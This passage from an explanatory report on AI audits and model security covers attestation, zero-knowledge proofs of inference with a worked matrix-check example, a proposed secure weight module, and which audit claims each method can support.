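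It matters which version an auditor tests, because the compressed model scored lower on general knowledge. The design lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the audit result applies only to the compressed version. A regulator would need separate evidence that the original behaves the same way.

The design also depends on the hardware's security. An auditor could reduce this dependence by running the same test on chips from several makers and comparing the results, since a forged result from one chip would differ from the others. But every additional chip would hold the secret weights and questions, so a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

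The non-profit OpenMined used its privacy software, PySyft, to try a related approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The aim was to let the institute evaluate a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. The trial was small, so it is better evidence that organisations can agree on such an arrangement than that the arrangement would work for a full evaluation of a frontier model.

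### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. It relies on mathematics instead of a shielded processor, so attacks like DDRop don't affect it. For a language model, the host first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. After answering a question, the host proves that the committed weights, applied to that question, give that answer.

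The customer can check the proof much faster than the host can produce it. A simple example, which hides nothing, shows why checking can be so quick. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a host claims that grid *A* times grid *B* equals grid *C*. The customer picks a random list of numbers, *r*, and checks whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*.

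For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host claims that the last number is 51. If *r* is (2, 3), the left side is (104, 236) and the right side is (104, 239), which exposes the error. For 4,096-by-4,096 grids, the usual method of multiplying *A* and *B* takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, in which the customer sees only commitments to the secret numbers.

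Producing the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes per token for Llama-2-7B, and an estimate that a system called zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. They call such methods impractical for commercial services.

More recent results are faster, although the systems cover different amounts of work on different hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) describes a system for proving how a model was trained. A proof covering 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion.

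The 18-day estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. As with the replay check on outgoing traffic, a model can process a finished reply in one pass, so one proof can cover many tokens. *zkLLMPoT* reports a proving time of about a quarter of a second per token for its largest model. That is still too slow to prove every reply in a busy service, since the GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' test generated 512 tokens from a smaller model in about 2.5 seconds.

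A host could instead prove a random sample of replies. At 130.6 seconds each, 60 proofs would take a little over two hours and give a 95% chance of catching a host that used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies.

*NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of the model, so many machines can work on different layers at the same time. Each proof is about 7 kilobytes, but the paper's measurements only cover models with layers up to 768 numbers wide, far narrower than those of current large models.

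*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method that checks only a sample of the calculation. Committing to the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer needs about 12 milliseconds to check a proof. But each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the model's weights. A host that wanted to keep its weights secret would have to limit how many proofs it gave out.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't hide a customer's model from its host, because the host needs the weights to produce the proof. They are more useful to a developer that wants to keep its own weights secret while proving to customers that it is running the promised model. Fully homomorphic encryption would let a host calculate with encrypted weights or data without decrypting them, but Anderson and colleagues judge it too slow for AI by many orders of magnitude.

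### A secure weight module

Even the best confidential computing systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* proposes replacing these systems with a secure weight module, a single sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations. Users could send it questions and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. It would also have no operating system or hypervisor for an intruder to take over.

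Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that work similarly. Those devices need only simple chips, whereas a weight module would need the equivalent of a full GPU. Its memory would have one area for the weights, which the owner could write only once, and another for questions and answers. Fixed connections would prevent weights from moving into the second area. The module would also have to erase its secrets if it detected an attempt to open it.

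The paper estimates that the complete module is several years away. Existing standards for tamper resistance weren't written to address attacks by the most capable states, and leading firms estimate that protection against those states will take 18 months to four years to develop. Engineers would then have to combine that protection with a fast AI chip, ideally with less than a 10% loss of performance, and find a way to update the device without giving an intruder another way in.

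However well a device protects a model, someone with access to enough of the model's answers could still train an imitation. Cryptographers have spent decades working out which operations a sealed device can perform without revealing its key, but nobody has done equivalent work for AI models.

### Which audit claims this evidence supports

Of the five claims an audit might verify, these methods best support the claim that the right model is running. An attestation can establish this if the approved software hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in the signed report. Measuring the software alone isn't enough, because the same program could load a different model. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that the right model produced an individual answer, without relying on the chip maker.

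The same hash can also show that nobody has altered the model since the customer recorded the original, though not before then.

Attestations support only a small part of the claim that the defences work. They can show that memory protection is active on a particular machine, and an auditor can test whether the key-release service refuses unapproved software. Neither check reveals whether an employee keeps an unencrypted copy of the weights on another machine.

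For the same reason, these proofs can't establish that nobody has stolen a developer's model or leaked a customer's. Suppose a host trained a law firm's adapter on an ordinary machine in January and moved it to a confidential virtual machine in March. The attestation from March could be accurate even if an administrator had copied the adapter in February. Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs would also be the same whether or not a copy existed.

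A customer could get much better evidence if the host trained the adapter inside a trusted execution environment and let it leave only in encrypted form. The key-release log would then list every machine that had been able to decrypt the adapter since its creation, so an auditor could concentrate on those machines. *AI Security Priorities* notes that current work on confidential computing focuses mainly on running models, and calls for projects that extend it to training. An attacker who used a method like DDRop on one of the listed machines could still copy the adapter without adding an entry to the log.
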